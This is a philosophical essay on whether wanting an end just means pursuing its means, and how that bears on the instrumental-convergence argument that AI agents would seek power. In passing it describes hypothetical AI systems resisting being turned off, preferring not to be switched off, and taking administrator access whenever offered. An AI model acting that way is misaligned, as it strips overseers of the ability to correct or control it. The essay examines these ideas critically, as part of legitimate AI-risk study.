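# Defining wanting by the pursuit of means, and what it does to claims that agents seek power

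## How wanting is read off the pursuit of means

People usually judge what someone wants by watching what that person does to get it. Philosophers disagree about whether such pursuit is only a sign of wanting or is what wanting consists in. The answer matters to a well-known argument that artificial agents with almost any goal would seek power. A simple machine shows where the difficulty starts. Suppose a delivery robot drives to a charging station every day. An observer who knows only this could describe the robot in at least three ways:

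- It wants to deliver parcels, and it charges because a flat battery would stop the deliveries.
- It wants to be charged, and it carries parcels only because its owner lets it back to the station after each round.
- It wants nothing. Its program contains a fixed route, and the station is a stop on the route.

All three descriptions lead us to expect the daily visits we see. An observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of its probabilities under each. If all three descriptions make the daily visit practically certain, that ratio is 1, and the odds are the same after a thousand visits as they were at the start.

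Other observations would help, but only partly. If the station is moved across the yard, a robot on a fixed route will drive to the empty spot where it used to be. But so will a robot that wants to deliver parcels and has not noticed the move. An agent's actions depend on both its wants and its beliefs, so an observer can often keep a mistaken guess about the wants by changing the guess about the beliefs. Sayre-McCord (1989), in *Functional Explanations and Reasons as Causes*, borrows a human case from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a respected art critic praises a mediocre work by his son. Perhaps he would like the work whoever had made it, perhaps love has blinded him to its faults, or perhaps he knows it is mediocre and wants it sold so that he won't have to support his son. The praise fits all three explanations, although what the critic would do if, say, the son came into money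 depends on which one is true.

An observer with enough freedom in choosing which beliefs to attribute can find wants in anything. Sayre-McCord imagines someone who insists that rocks "want" to make people happy. This person also insists that rocks "believe" the best way to do so is to stay passive and let gravity and slingshots push them around, so nothing a rock does will contradict the claim.

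One way to exclude the rock is to require planning. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, considers only systems that use a model of the world to choose actions leading to outcomes they rate highly, or that do something close enough to this that we can predict them as if they did. This excludes thermostats and randomly twitching robots but includes MuZero, a program that learns a model of a game and uses it to plan its moves. People sometimes plan, as when they arrange a trip to San Francisco, and sometimes act in a way closer to a reflex, as when they pull a hand off a hot stove. The robot on a fixed route is more like the hand on the stove. Carlsmith does not assume that an observer can easily tell which kind of process is at work, and an observer clearly can't tell from the robot's visits alone.

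### Ends, means, power and capability

An *end* is what an agent wants for itself, and a *means* is what it seeks because it helps to bring an end about. The same thing can be both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of a father who wants his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would lose sleep otherwise. (So there is a fourth description of the robot, on which it wants charge for itself and for the deliveries as well.)

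"Want" and "desire" here both mean the state of being in favor of some outcome. People disagree about what that state consists of. When a person wants tea, she usually makes a cup or feels the urge to, the thought of tea pleases her and keeps coming back, and tea seems like a good idea. These things mostly occur together in people, so we rarely have to ask which of them *is* the wanting, but a robot may show us only the tea-making.

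The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get". This sign can mislead in either direction, and the encyclopedia gives an example of each. Someone who craves a mango but has none in the house may not feel like going to the shop, so she wants a mango without trying to get one. A woman with a stutter tends to act so as to stutter, but nobody would conclude that she wants to.

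*Power* is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, whether through resources, access, influence or continuing to operate. By this definition, a full battery is a small amount of power. *Capability* is what a system can do when someone, or something in the system itself, directs it at a task. It is easy to confuse with wanting because a lack of either can produce the same inaction. If the robot misses its charge, it may have no end that charging would serve, it may not know where the station is, or it may have a broken wheel. Carlsmith points out that everyday explanations of what people do already separate their objectives from their picture of the world and their abilities.

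The rest of the argument relies on a distinction between claims that are true by definition and claims that an observation could refute. When the meanings of the words guarantee that a claim is true, no observation could count against it, but this is because the claim rules nothing out. "Every means is a means to something" is true by definition, whereas a single missed day would refute "The robot charges every day."

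### The argument that almost any agent seeks power

The argument fits in three lines:

1. Power helps with almost any end.
2. Whoever wants an end seeks what helps to bring it about.
3. So almost any agent seeks power.

An early version comes from the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007, published in 2008), he predicted that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would, among other things, tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present unless someone explicitly counteracted them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom credited Omohundro's work in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and gave the idea that agents with very different ends would pursue some of the same means its usual name, instrumental convergence. Neither made much explicit use of the word "power", as Tarsney (2025) observes in *Will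 artificial agents pursue power by default?* Later writers, including Carlsmith, made power central. The term covers most of the original list, since survival, resources and information all add to what an agent can bring about.

The support for line 1 is mostly common sense. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, notes that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. There are exceptions, such as the goal of turning oneself off, which he sets aside as perverse and of little relevance to most real systems. But line 1 also seems partly true by definition. Carlsmith roughly defines power as whatever is useful in a given environment to many different agents with many different objectives. On that definition, power is bound to help, but we still need observation to learn which particular things count as power.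 For example, we can check that electricity is useful to a delivery robot whatever its errands, and that money is useful to most companies.

*Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, compares agents to drivers who have different destinations but almost all have to stop for fuel at some point. An observer can therefore predict the fuel stop without knowing the destination, but learns very little about the destination from seeing the stop. The more ends a means serves, the easier it is to predict and the weaker it is as evidence of any one of them. The same problem arises with the robot that visits its charger. It would charge with nearly any end, so we can't tell from its visits which end it has or, given its fixed route, whether it has one.

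### Definition or regularity

Line 2 makes the argument hard to assess, because it could be either a definition of wanting or a claim about how agents generally behave.

Omohundro's own formulations show how easily a claim about what would serve an agent's goal can be confused with a claim about what the agent will do. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing none, then you should try to keep yourself from being turned off. "The logic is not complicated," he adds, and the reasoning is right. But the "should" concerns which action would serve the goal. We can predict what a chess robot will do only if we add that it does what would serve its goal. Omohundro had added this assumption years earlier. In his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), given in March 2008, he defined an intelligent system as one that attempts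 to accomplish some goal by taking the actions most likely to accomplish it. Tarsney likewise describes artificial agents, very roughly, as systems with goals and beliefs that behave in whatever ways they believe will best achieve the goals. Line 2 must be true of anything that meets these descriptions.

Suppose line 2 defines wanting an end as seeking what one takes to help with it. The robot has parcels waiting, a low battery, working wheels, and a station marked on its map as the place to charge, but it parks in a corner and stays there. By this definition, the robot didn't want to deliver the parcels, so it isn't an example of an agent that wants an end and doesn't seek the means. Nobody could ever produce such an example, because any agent that fails to pursue the means doesn't count as wanting the end.

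This reading causes a problem when we use wants to predict behaviour. It lets us say that the robot wants to deliver parcels only after we have seen it pursue the means to delivery, and charging is one of those means. If charging was part of our evidence for the want, "It wants to deliver, so it will charge" adds little to what we have already seen. If we instead inferred the want from *other* means, such as driving round roadworks or waiting for someone to open a door, then the claim that it will charge is a real prediction. But that prediction assumes that a system which has pursued some of the means to an end will go on to pursue the rest, which is an assumption about systems of this kind and doesn't follow from the meaning of "want".

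If agents by definition do what they believe will best achieve their goals, whether a given machine is an agent is still a factual question. Omohundro applies his reasoning to anything that is trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. But a committee may try to accomplish a goal without reliably taking the actions most likely to achieve it.

Suppose instead that line 2 reports a regularity, that things that want an end generally do seek what helps with it. Then the conclusion is informative, and it could be false. People who want to finish a thesis sometimes don't open the file for a month, whether because they overlook the means or because they want something else more. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that money would serve many of his goals but denies that he would therefore rob a bank. Bostrom allows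 for overlooked means, since he holds that more intelligent agents are more likely to recognise a useful means, where intelligence is skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. So the regularity might hold more reliably for very capable machines than for people. That's a reasonable conjecture, but testing it requires some mark of wanting other than the pursuit of means. For example, an engineer might open the robot's software and find a stored score that rises with every parcel delivered, which the program uses to compare possible actions. If that counts as wanting to deliver, then trials could test whether the robot charges when it needs to.

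Someone who defends line 2 as obvious, because an agent that never pursues the means can't really want the end, is treating it as a definition. If the same person then warns that a machine we already describe as wanting something will therefore seek power, the warning depends on the regularity, and it is a mistake to support it with the obviousness of the definition.

The choice between the two predates worries about AI. Sayre-McCord describes how philosophers disagreed about how to explain human action. Carl Hempel held that explaining an act by the agent's reasons relies on an unstated general law connecting reasons of that sort with acts of that sort. Others held that the connection is conceptual, and some of them concluded that wants cannot cause actions, because they accepted a principle they took from Hume that a cause and its effect must be logically independent. Sayre-McCord thinks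 the connection can be both conceptual and causal, because we pick out wants by what they do. If he is right, line 2 may be partly definition and partly discovery, and we would need to work out which part is which.

Whether an agent that fails to pursue the means can still want the end depends on what a want is, and there are four main accounts. On the dispositional account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the most widely held, to want parcels delivered is to be disposed to do what one believes would get them delivered. The revealed-preference approach in economics identifies preference with a consistent pattern of choice, regardless of the chooser's inner states. Soares's wanting "in the behaviourist sense", meaning reliable steering toward an outcome, is related to both. Functionalists and interpretationists treat a want as a role in a larger pattern of belief,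 desire and action, so a delivery robot's failure to recharge once shows little about what it wants. On the fourth account, a want is something that *explains* pursuit, such as a disposition to take pleasure in the outcome or the outcome's appearing good, so a robot could want its parcels delivered and still do nothing to deliver them.

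## The view that wanting an end is being disposed to take the means

Anscombe called trying to get something a *sign* of wanting it, which leaves open what wanting itself is. Defenders of the dispositional account hold that wanting is a readiness to act. When someone wants tea, the pleasant thought of it and the feeling that it would be a good idea usually accompany this readiness, but in their view aren't part of the wanting. The readiness itself is difficult to define.

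On the dispositional view, to want *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that bring *p* about. This definition usually replaces a simpler one, on which to want something is to be trying to get it. The simpler definition implies that someone who craves a mango but won't go to the shop doesn't want one. A glass on a shelf is fragile because it would break if something hit it, and in the same way a person can want a mango all afternoon without going to get one, because she would go if the shop were nearer.

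This definition covers people who want things without pursuing them, but it ignores what the agent thinks she is doing. The philosopher Donald Davidson described a man who flicks a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a burglar. If he turns on the light whenever he comes home, he is disposed to act in ways that alert burglars, but he doesn't want to alert anyone. The woman with the stutter is a problem for the same reason. The definition can also miss things an agent does want. If someone has moved the charging station and the delivery robot hasn't noticed, the robot may still want to be charged even though what it is disposed to do won't get it charged.

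Robert Stalnaker's 1984 definition, quoted in Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018), takes beliefs into account. To want *p* is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring *p* about "in a world in which one's beliefs, whatever they are, were true". If the man's beliefs were true, flicking the switch would light the room and alert nobody. Driving to the old spot would likewise get the robot charged if its map of the yard were correct.

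Michael Smith defended an account of this kind in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and developed it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith understands a desire as a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. He distinguishes desires from beliefs by what happens to them when they conflict with perception. When I see that my cup is empty, I tend to stop believing that there is tea in it, but if I want there to be tea in it, I tend to keep wanting that and to be disposed to put some there.

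On this account, whoever wants an end is by definition disposed to do what she believes would bring it about. A long-running argument about a vending machine helps to clarify how much behaviour this disposition guarantees.

### Why thirst puts a coin in a slot

Thomas Nagel thought it mysterious that thirst could get anyone to put a coin in a slot. Thirst might explain drinking. To explain the coin we have to add that the person understands money and vending machines, and Nagel complained that we still have no account of how this understanding combines with thirst to produce the action. Stephen Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, lists three answers that someone might give straight away:

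- Human minds happen to work in such a way that a desire for an end, together with a belief about the means, produces motivation to take the means.
- The desire and the belief produce a second desire, for the means, and this second desire moves the person to act.
- People already have a standing desire to take the means to their ends, whatever those are. Natural selection would favour creatures that had it.

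All three answers rest on facts about human psychology that could have been otherwise. Christine Korsgaard therefore asked us to imagine a being who can work out the means to her ends but is not motivated by what she works out. We could also imagine people whose desire for a drink moves them to do things that they think will prevent them from getting one. They would seem irrational to us, not just unusual, but the three answers treat their psychology and ours as equally brute facts. Nagel and Korsgaard concluded that desire alone can't explain why a rational agent takes the means to her ends, and that she does so at least partly because she recognises that she ought to. Wallace (2001) similarly argues that instrumental rationality requires a capacity for active self-determination beyond beliefs and desires. If even buying a drink requires something besides desire, then perhaps moral action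 doesn't require desire.

Finlay starts from a claim that his opponents seem to accept, that desiring an end involves some motivation toward it. Motivation is always toward doing something, but an end need not be something one can do. A mother can want her children to be happy, for example, and their being happy isn't an action of hers. Nor does she simply want to make them happy, since she would have what she wanted if they managed it themselves. Finlay concludes that motivation toward an end must be motivation toward making the end so. And to believe that something is a means to an end just is to believe that it is part of making the end so, or would help. Anyone motivated toward the end is therefore already motivated toward what she takes to be the means, so Korsgaard's being is impossible. Someone who works out the means and still has no motivation at all didn't want the end.

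Finlay thinks the gap looks real only because of how we describe the action. A woman at a vending machine who is asked what she is doing will probably say that she's getting a drink, even though she is also pushing small metal disks through a slot. Drinking requires a belief just as inserting the coin does, so we can't separate the two by saying that drinking comes straight from thirst. Nobody has a motive to swallow until they believe there is liquid in their mouth.

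If this is right, wanting an end is linked by definition to having motivation toward the means, but only because Finlay requires very little for something to count as motivation. In his example, Jason wants an intimate relationship with his brother's wife, Libby. Jason is a decent man, and he never in his life flirts with her, undermines the marriage or lets anyone find out. Finlay finds the motivation in Jason's thinking. When Jason gets a job offer from abroad, he may for a moment count the separation from Libby as a reason to turn it down, and then recoil from the thought. Finlay counts that moment of weighing as enough, and also a brief mental search for some way to get what one wants, even if one knows there isn't any. A thirsty man whose only coins are prized commemorative quarters can want a soda, see that the quarters would buy it, and reasonably keep them, and his desire may survive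 only as "keeping an eye out".

Finlay makes a stronger claim about cases where nothing stands in the way. To seek an end is to try to get closer to it from where one is, so someone who has found a satisfactory means stops seeking the end unless she takes some further step. This is close to an ordinary prediction about behaviour, but it applies only when no other motive competes or inhibits, and we can't learn from the meaning of "want" whether a particular agent is in that position.

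Strictly speaking, Finlay rejects the dispositional account. He thinks that actively wanting something is a mental activity, and that a "dispositional desire" is just a disposition to engage in it. His argument also works only against people who agree that motivation is essential to wanting. He supports that premise mostly with the intuition that nothing else could be essential, and says he has no space to examine alternatives, such as theories based on pleasure, value or learning. Someone who holds one of those theories can still imagine Korsgaard's being without contradiction.

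### Kant's condition about reason

The best-known principle of this kind comes from Kant's *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). Kant held that whoever wills an end also wills the indispensable means that are in his control, "insofar as reason has decisive influence on his actions". He called this analytic, meaning that it only spells out what the concept of willing already contains. When I will something as my own effect, I already think of myself as causing it, and so as using means. Finding out which means work is a separate task. For example, I need geometry to learn that I can bisect a line by drawing two arcs from its endpoints. But if I know that this is the only way, and I completely will the result, then I also will drawing the arcs.

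Kant's principle is more demanding than Finlay's, since it requires the agent to will the means and not just think of them briefly. But it covers far fewer cases. It applies to willing, which is more than wanting, so it doesn't cover Jason, who wants Libby but never wills anything about her. It also applies only to means the agent can't do without, so it doesn't cover someone who could take either the bus or the train. And because of the clause about reason, a person could will the end, know the only means to it, and still not will the means, if reason doesn't govern their actions.

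How much does that clause contribute? Cox (2020), in *Constitutivism about Instrumental Desire and Introspective Belief*, examines a similar claim about Jane, who wants to keep her health and believes that exercise is a means to it. The claim is that if Jane is fully rational, she must want to exercise. Cox notes that "fully rational" could mean two things here:

- Jane meets every requirement of rationality. Then she must want to exercise, but only because wanting the means is one of the requirements. In the same way, anyone who fully complies with the law has paid her taxes.
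- Jane is *disposed* to meet the requirements, and nothing is stopping her. This gives us a reason to expect her to want to exercise. But Cox thinks that the connection between a disposition and its display is at best a law of nature, so it is still possible that she won't.

Cox criticises one argument for Smith's view that wanting a means is just wanting the end and believing that the means would serve it, with the two suitably related. He thinks the view is better supported by the fact that our desires for means come and go with the desires and beliefs that explain them. In *Instrumental desires, instrumental rationality*, Smith treats taking the means as a matter of coherence among an agent's desires and beliefs. People can be incoherent, so we can't infer from a requirement of coherence what any particular person will do.

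Only the second meaning of "rational" is useful for prediction, and we need evidence, other than the behaviour we hope to predict, that the agent is rational in this sense.

### Dispositions without wants, and wants without dispositions

The woman with the stutter is not a counterexample to the version of the account that includes beliefs, because her way of speaking doesn't come from a belief that it will make her stutter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a harder case from Dennis Stampe. A nervous tennis player believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault, and the belief itself makes her likely to serve that way. She is then disposed to do something she believes will bring about a double fault, even though she doesn't want one.

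A defender can reply that she is disposed to do only this one thing. The account requires a disposition to take *whatever* actions she believes would bring the fault about, and she presumably has no inclination to step over the baseline or hit the ball into the crowd. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau instead suggest defining desires by their function. A desire is then a state whose function is to produce action, and a belief that one is about to double fault doesn't have the function of causing double faults.

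The first of these replies is less help with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on radios. In Quinn's original, the man isn't hoping to hear music or the news. In Graham Oddie's version, which Atheist Ethicist retells, a demon has put a chip in the man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach whenever he believes he can. What he does depends on his beliefs, and he does it with every radio he comes across, so he seems to pass the test. Yet it is strange to say that he *wants* the radios to be on.

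One could answer that the chip is too crude, since it works only on radios within reach. If the man also bought batteries, saved up for more radios and argued with people who turned them off, it would be more natural to say that he wants them on, however pointless the want. But some people will feel that this is just more of the same behaviour and that something is still missing. Anscombe herself thought wanting took more than trying, and Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* quotes her requirement that a person see what he wants "under the aspect of some good". Smith has also come to require more than a readiness to act. His *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024) counts both dispositions to act and dispositions to feel pleasure as part of desiring something for itself, and the man with the radios has only the first kind. Smith adds that coherence requires someone who has the second kind to have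 the first, which implies that a person can have one without the other.

The opposite difficulty comes from wants that no action could serve. Someone may want never to have been born, or want pi to be a rational number, or want a committee to choose her without her doing anything about it. Acting on that last desire would defeat it. Wall (2009), in *Are there passive desires?*, argues that desires like the last one aren't real counterexamples once we look closely at their content and at when we ascribe them. A defender could also call all of these mere wishes. Smith doesn't think much depends on the word, and is willing to restate his theory in terms of "pro-attitudes", a broader class that includes hopes and wishes.

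In *Responding to Normativity*, Finlay gives three replies to the case of a fan who wants the Chicago Cubs to win the World Series but seems unable to help. First, perhaps the fan really wants to *savour* a victory, and he can do something about that. Second, perhaps he does start thinking of ways to help and stops when he finds none, which would explain why fans shout advice at the television. Third, Finlay argues that if his rivals propose that the desire shows itself in efforts to find out whether the team won, they have to explain how it differs from a desire to know the result.

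Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, warns against the easier reply that the fan *would* bring about a win if he were able to, and so has the disposition after all. If we describe the circumstances that trigger a disposition broadly enough, we can credit anyone who has a desire with a disposition to act on it. Nothing that people did or failed to do could then count against the account.

### Whether the definition makes the theory of motivation empty

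A similar worry applies to the Humean theory of motivation, named after David Hume, which these definitions of desire often serve to support. In Sinhababu's formulation, its central claim is that action requires a desire and only one other mental state, a belief about means. Finlay describes in *Responding to Normativity* how the definition of desire can make this seemingly substantial claim about the mind empty.

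Finlay uses Stephen Darwall's story of Roberta, who learns how textile workers in the southern United States are suffering and sets out to help the campaign for labour reform. As Darwall tells it, no earlier desire explains this, and she acts because she recognises that the workers' plight is a reason to help. This looks like a counterexample to the Humean theory. But if to desire something is simply to be motivated toward it, then Roberta acquires a desire to help as soon as she is motivated to, whatever motivated her. The theory survives, but the desire no longer explains anything, since she has it because she is motivated. Finlay thinks the dispositional definition does only a little better. Dispositions can at least be causes, but every coherent account of what causes an action will include a disposition to perform it, so the theory still rules nothing out.

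His own solution is to identify desiring with mental activity that aims at an end for its own sake. Jason's fleeting thoughts come from this activity, which happens before any outward action and can help to cause it. Explaining an action by saying that the person had *some* desire is still uninformative, but naming the desire is informative. For example, saying that a woman went to the vending machine because she wanted a soda rules out that she went just to get rid of her change, and we could have been wrong about which it was.

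The solution has drawbacks. Finlay relies on an unanalysed notion of *aiming* at an end, which he admits he can't explain in terms of desire. We may understand this notion well enough when it's applied to a person. For the delivery robot, we would have to say what it takes for something in its software to aim at delivering parcels, which is most of what we wanted to know. Finlay also denies that we desire things we pursue purely as means. We go to the dentist, but on reflection we will usually admit that we don't want to. If he's right, an agent that seeks power only for the sake of something else doesn't, strictly speaking, want power.

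### Wanting milk, but not spoiled milk

The arguments so far have been about whether a want always comes with a disposition to pursue it. Another question is which means the disposition covers. In *Getting what you want*, Grant and Phillips-Brown (2019) argue against the principle that if a person wants *p*, she is disposed to do what she believes will bring *p* about. This principle sounds like the dispositional account itself.

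Millie is eating a chocolate chip cookie and says that she wants to drink some milk, but that the milk in the refrigerator is spoiled. She could easily walk over and drink it, and she knows that she would then be drinking milk. She doesn't, and Grant and Phillips-Brown hold that she isn't even disposed to. So she wants to drink milk but isn't disposed to do the one thing she believes would lead to her drinking milk.

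Millie was not speaking loosely when she said she wanted to drink milk, even though she wants *fresh* milk. Grant and Phillips-Brown compare her with two people at a party in London who both tell the other guests that they live in Paris. Brigitte's home is just outside the city limits, and if someone presses her she has to take the claim back. Yannick lives in the Marais, a district of Paris, so he could have been more specific, but he has nothing to take back. Millie is more like Yannick, because it is true both that she wants to drink fresh milk and that she wants to drink milk.

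Another objection is that Millie *is* disposed to drink the spoiled milk, but her other desires, such as not wanting to be sick, stop her. Competing desires do sometimes prevent people from acting. Portia wants a Porsche because she would enjoy driving fast and making her friends envious, but she doesn't buy one because it would ruin her. Portia is still attracted to something about the purchase, whereas Millie isn't attracted to the spoiled milk at all, since it lacks the taste, the texture and even the look that she likes in milk.

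Trina's case is cleaner because no competing desire holds her back. Her neighbour has put up a full-scale plastic replica of Michelangelo's *David* in plain view of her kitchen window, and she wants someone to plant a tree in her yard today that will hide it. She believes the only trees she can get today are bonsais. If someone offered to plant a bonsai for her, at no cost or inconvenience, she wouldn't mind, but she wouldn't care either, so she isn't disposed to have it planted.

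Grant and Phillips-Brown conclude that desires are *ways-specific*, meaning that a person can want *p* and have a desire that only some ways of bringing *p* about would satisfy. They keep a revised principle, on which people are disposed to do what they believe will satisfy their desires. Applying it requires an exact description of the outcomes that would satisfy the desire, because approximate descriptions lead to silly results. Every outcome that satisfies Millie's desire is one in which she drinks fresh milk or sprains her ankle, but she isn't disposed to bring about one or the other by whatever method is handy. Drinking fresh milk and poisoning her mother would also satisfy her desire, but she isn't disposed to do both.

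A defender of the dispositional account can accept all this, since the revised principle still ties desires to dispositions. But we can then infer less from an ordinary report of what someone wants. If we know only that Millie wants milk and believes that all the available milk is spoiled, we can't tell whether she is disposed to drink it. The revised principle also risks becoming irrefutable, because whenever someone turned down an effective means, we could say that her desire must have been for something more specific. Grant and Phillips-Brown avoid this in their own cases because they have evidence other than the refusal. We know what Millie enjoys about milk and that Trina wanted the tree to hide a statue.

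So wanting something need not dispose an agent to get it by every route that would work. The robot's owner wants her parcels delivered, but she may have no inclination to have them thrown over a fence, even if each one would land at the right address. Thorstad refuses to rob a bank, although money would serve many of his goals. He might be like Portia, in that he feels some pull toward the robbery but his other wants outweigh it, or like Millie, in that stolen money isn't what he wants. If his other wants weakened, he would start to look tempted only in the first case.

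## The view that preference is a pattern in choices

Thorstad won't rob a bank, but we can't tell from his refusal whether he is tempted. Many economists would say that they don't need to know, and would leave that question to psychologists. In the revealed-preference approach, a statement about what someone prefers describes what they choose, or would choose if they were offered the options. Saying that Thorstad prefers his present savings to the proceeds of a robbery just means that he chooses the savings.

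Paul Samuelson started this approach in a 1938 paper. At the time, economists explained what people buy by the utility they get from it, but nobody knew how to measure utility. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), Samuelson wanted to get the same predictions about demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. His main restriction, now called the weak axiom, is that someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could afford a second never buys the second when she could afford the first.

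Suppose a shopper has £6 a week to spend on tea and biscuits. In the first week tea costs £1 a packet and biscuits cost £2, and in the second week the prices are the other way round.

- She buys six packets of tea in the first week and six packets of biscuits in the second. This satisfies the axiom. Each purchase would have cost £12 in the other week, so she never turned down one of them for the other.
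- She buys three packets of biscuits in the first week and three packets of tea in the second. This violates the axiom. In each week she could have had the other week's purchase for £3, so the first week reveals a preference for the biscuits and the second a preference for the tea.

Two till receipts can be enough to refute the claim that a shopper has stable preferences. The weak axiom compares only two bundles at a time, and in 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended it to exclude longer cycles, such as revealing a preference for A over B, B over C, and C over A. He showed that the extended axiom has the same implications for demand as the old utility theory. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases. Economists now fit such functions to observed choices and use them to predict other choices. A higher number in these functions need not mean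 more pleasure or a stronger desire.

All of this is compatible with the view that preferences are states of mind and choices are merely good evidence of them. Beck separates the mathematical tools from two further claims. One is that choices are the only evidence economists should use. The other is an account of what preferring is, namely that preferences are *nothing but* patterns in choices.

### The case for ignoring the mind

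The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended an especially strict version in 2008, under the name "mindless economics". Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in Gul and Pesendorfer's paper: economists should test theories only against choices, two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of something. The sensible thought behind this is that if a model is only meant to predict what people buy, it can be shown wrong by a purchase but not by a brain scan.

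Dietrich and List reply that theories are often about more than the evidence for them. Archaeologists dig up pots and pans, but their theories are about how people lived. Similarly, even if we could observe only choices, it wouldn't follow that a theory of preference can only be about choices. What counts as evidence also changes as instruments improve, so Dietrich and List see no reason for economists to treat choices as their only evidence forever.

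Thoma (2021) defends the view more moderately in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, without denying that people have desires. She argues that people choose in very different ways, sometimes out of habit or on impulse and sometimes after long deliberation, and that researchers have also applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. If preferences are just patterns in choices, the theory covers all these cases without anyone having to work out the psychology first.

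Thoma also argues that the preferences in economists' models don't match well with the desires we ordinarily talk about. Suppose someone drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To describe her choices as consistent, an economist needs options such as "coffee on a morning without an important meeting". But she probably never formed an attitude to anything so specific, and her ordinary desires are just for the taste of coffee and for calm at meetings. In her *Reply to Hausman* (2023), Thoma recommends ascribing whatever preferences capture the choices, and only then asking which mental states explain the pattern.

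Treating preference as a pattern in choices is attractive when we are interested in machines, because we can say that a delivery robot prefers charging to standing idle without first deciding whether it has a mind. But a robot that follows a fixed route may go to the charger as consistently as one that plans, and then both count as having the same preference. We need to know which kind of robot we have to infer how it would behave in a new yard.

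### The umbrella

The best-known objection, which the philosopher Daniel Hausman has pressed for many years, is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Suppose Ann and Ben both take an umbrella to work. Ann thinks there is a 20% chance of rain, and getting wet would be a loss of 10 for her. Ben thinks there is a 50% chance, but he would only mind getting wet by 4. If they leave the umbrella at home, the expected losses are

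- Ann: 0.2 × 10 = 2
- Ben: 0.5 × 4 = 2

Suppose two people differ in how likely they think rain is and in how much they dislike getting wet, but for each of them the probability multiplied by the dislike is 2. If the nuisance of carrying an umbrella is 1, both take it, and if it is 3, both leave it at home. We could try heavier and lighter umbrellas, and both would always switch at 2. Someone who was certain of rain and disliked getting wet by 2 would make the same choices. So we can learn the product of the probability and the dislike from their choices, but not the two values separately.

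To separate them, we have to change something other than the umbrella. Suppose both hear a forecast of 30% and believe it. Ann's expected loss is now 3 and Ben's is 1.2, so if carrying the umbrella is a nuisance of 2, she takes it and he doesn't. But this works only because we assumed that we know what they believe after hearing the forecast. (There are methods for solving for beliefs and desires together, from choices among many gambles, but these need assumptions of their own.)

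The same thing happens with power. A system that acquires money may care a great deal about some end and think money has a small chance of helping, or it may care very little and think money is sure to help. If multiplying how much the system cares by the chance that money helps gives the same result in both cases, the two systems will give up as much to get the money. They may behave very differently once they learn more about what money can do.

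False beliefs cause a related problem. Beck retells Thoma's example of Sam, who eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it's avocado. Anyone who concluded that Sam prefers wasabi would predict her later choices wrongly. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts that economists must therefore describe the options in a way that fits the agent's beliefs, and calls this a "limited mentalism". On such a description, Sam chose a spoonful of what she took to be avocado. Preference can then still be choice, as long as the options are described as the chooser sees them.

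Beck doubts that the concession can stay limited. On Thoma's proposal, an economist should include a feature in the description of an option if the agent believes it may be present and would choose differently depending on whether it is. But the feature presumably makes a difference to her choice because she cares about it, so Beck thinks the economist is still relying on information about her motives. Thoma could reply that we can observe that a feature makes a difference without saying why it does. I think that reply is fair, but it doesn't help an observer who can see only the behaviour. For example, we don't know which options the robot was choosing between unless we know whether it had noticed that its charger had moved.

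Some preferences are also about things the agent can't choose. A chess player prefers some replies by her opponent to others, and a robot might prefer that its owner not switch it off. Neither has such a preference if preference is actual choice. We could instead define preference as what they would choose if the decision were theirs, but then it is no longer a pattern in anything we have seen them do.

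Amartya Sen objected in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973) that people who follow a social rule may choose as if they had preferences that they don't have. Two prisoners who would each do better by confessing may both keep quiet because they follow a rule against informing on people, and an observer would wrongly conclude that each likes the outcome of keeping quiet best. His *Rational Fools* (1977) criticises what he called "definitional egoism", the view that anyone who chooses consistently is by definition maximising their own utility. Both a saint and a swindler could fit that definition, so it can't show whether people are selfish. Hédoin (2016), in *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, finds that modern versions of revealed preference theory escape part of Sen's criticism but still have trouble with incomplete preferences.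 Someone who can't rank two careers must still take one, and her choice then looks like a preference.

### Why a summary of choices can't cause them

If a preference is a pattern in choices, it can't be what produces those choices. In Beck's example of ordering the vegetarian dish, "I chose it because I prefer it" would mean "I chose it because I chose it", or at best "because I usually choose it". Similarly, if a software agent takes administrator access whenever someone offers it, "it prefers having access" summarizes its choices well, but "it takes access because it prefers having access" adds nothing to that summary. "It seeks power because it prefers X" sounds more informative, since X is something other than access, such as finishing its assigned task. But on this account the preference for X is also just a pattern in choices, and we still need to know what connects those choices with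 taking access.

Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, replies that this objection relies on the wrong view of explanation. On her unificationist view, we can explain something by bringing many facts under one pattern, without naming a cause. So it can be true that someone chose an option because they preferred it, even if the preference is only a pattern in their choices. If one short utility function fits a thousand choices, we learn something when we see that the next choice fits it too.

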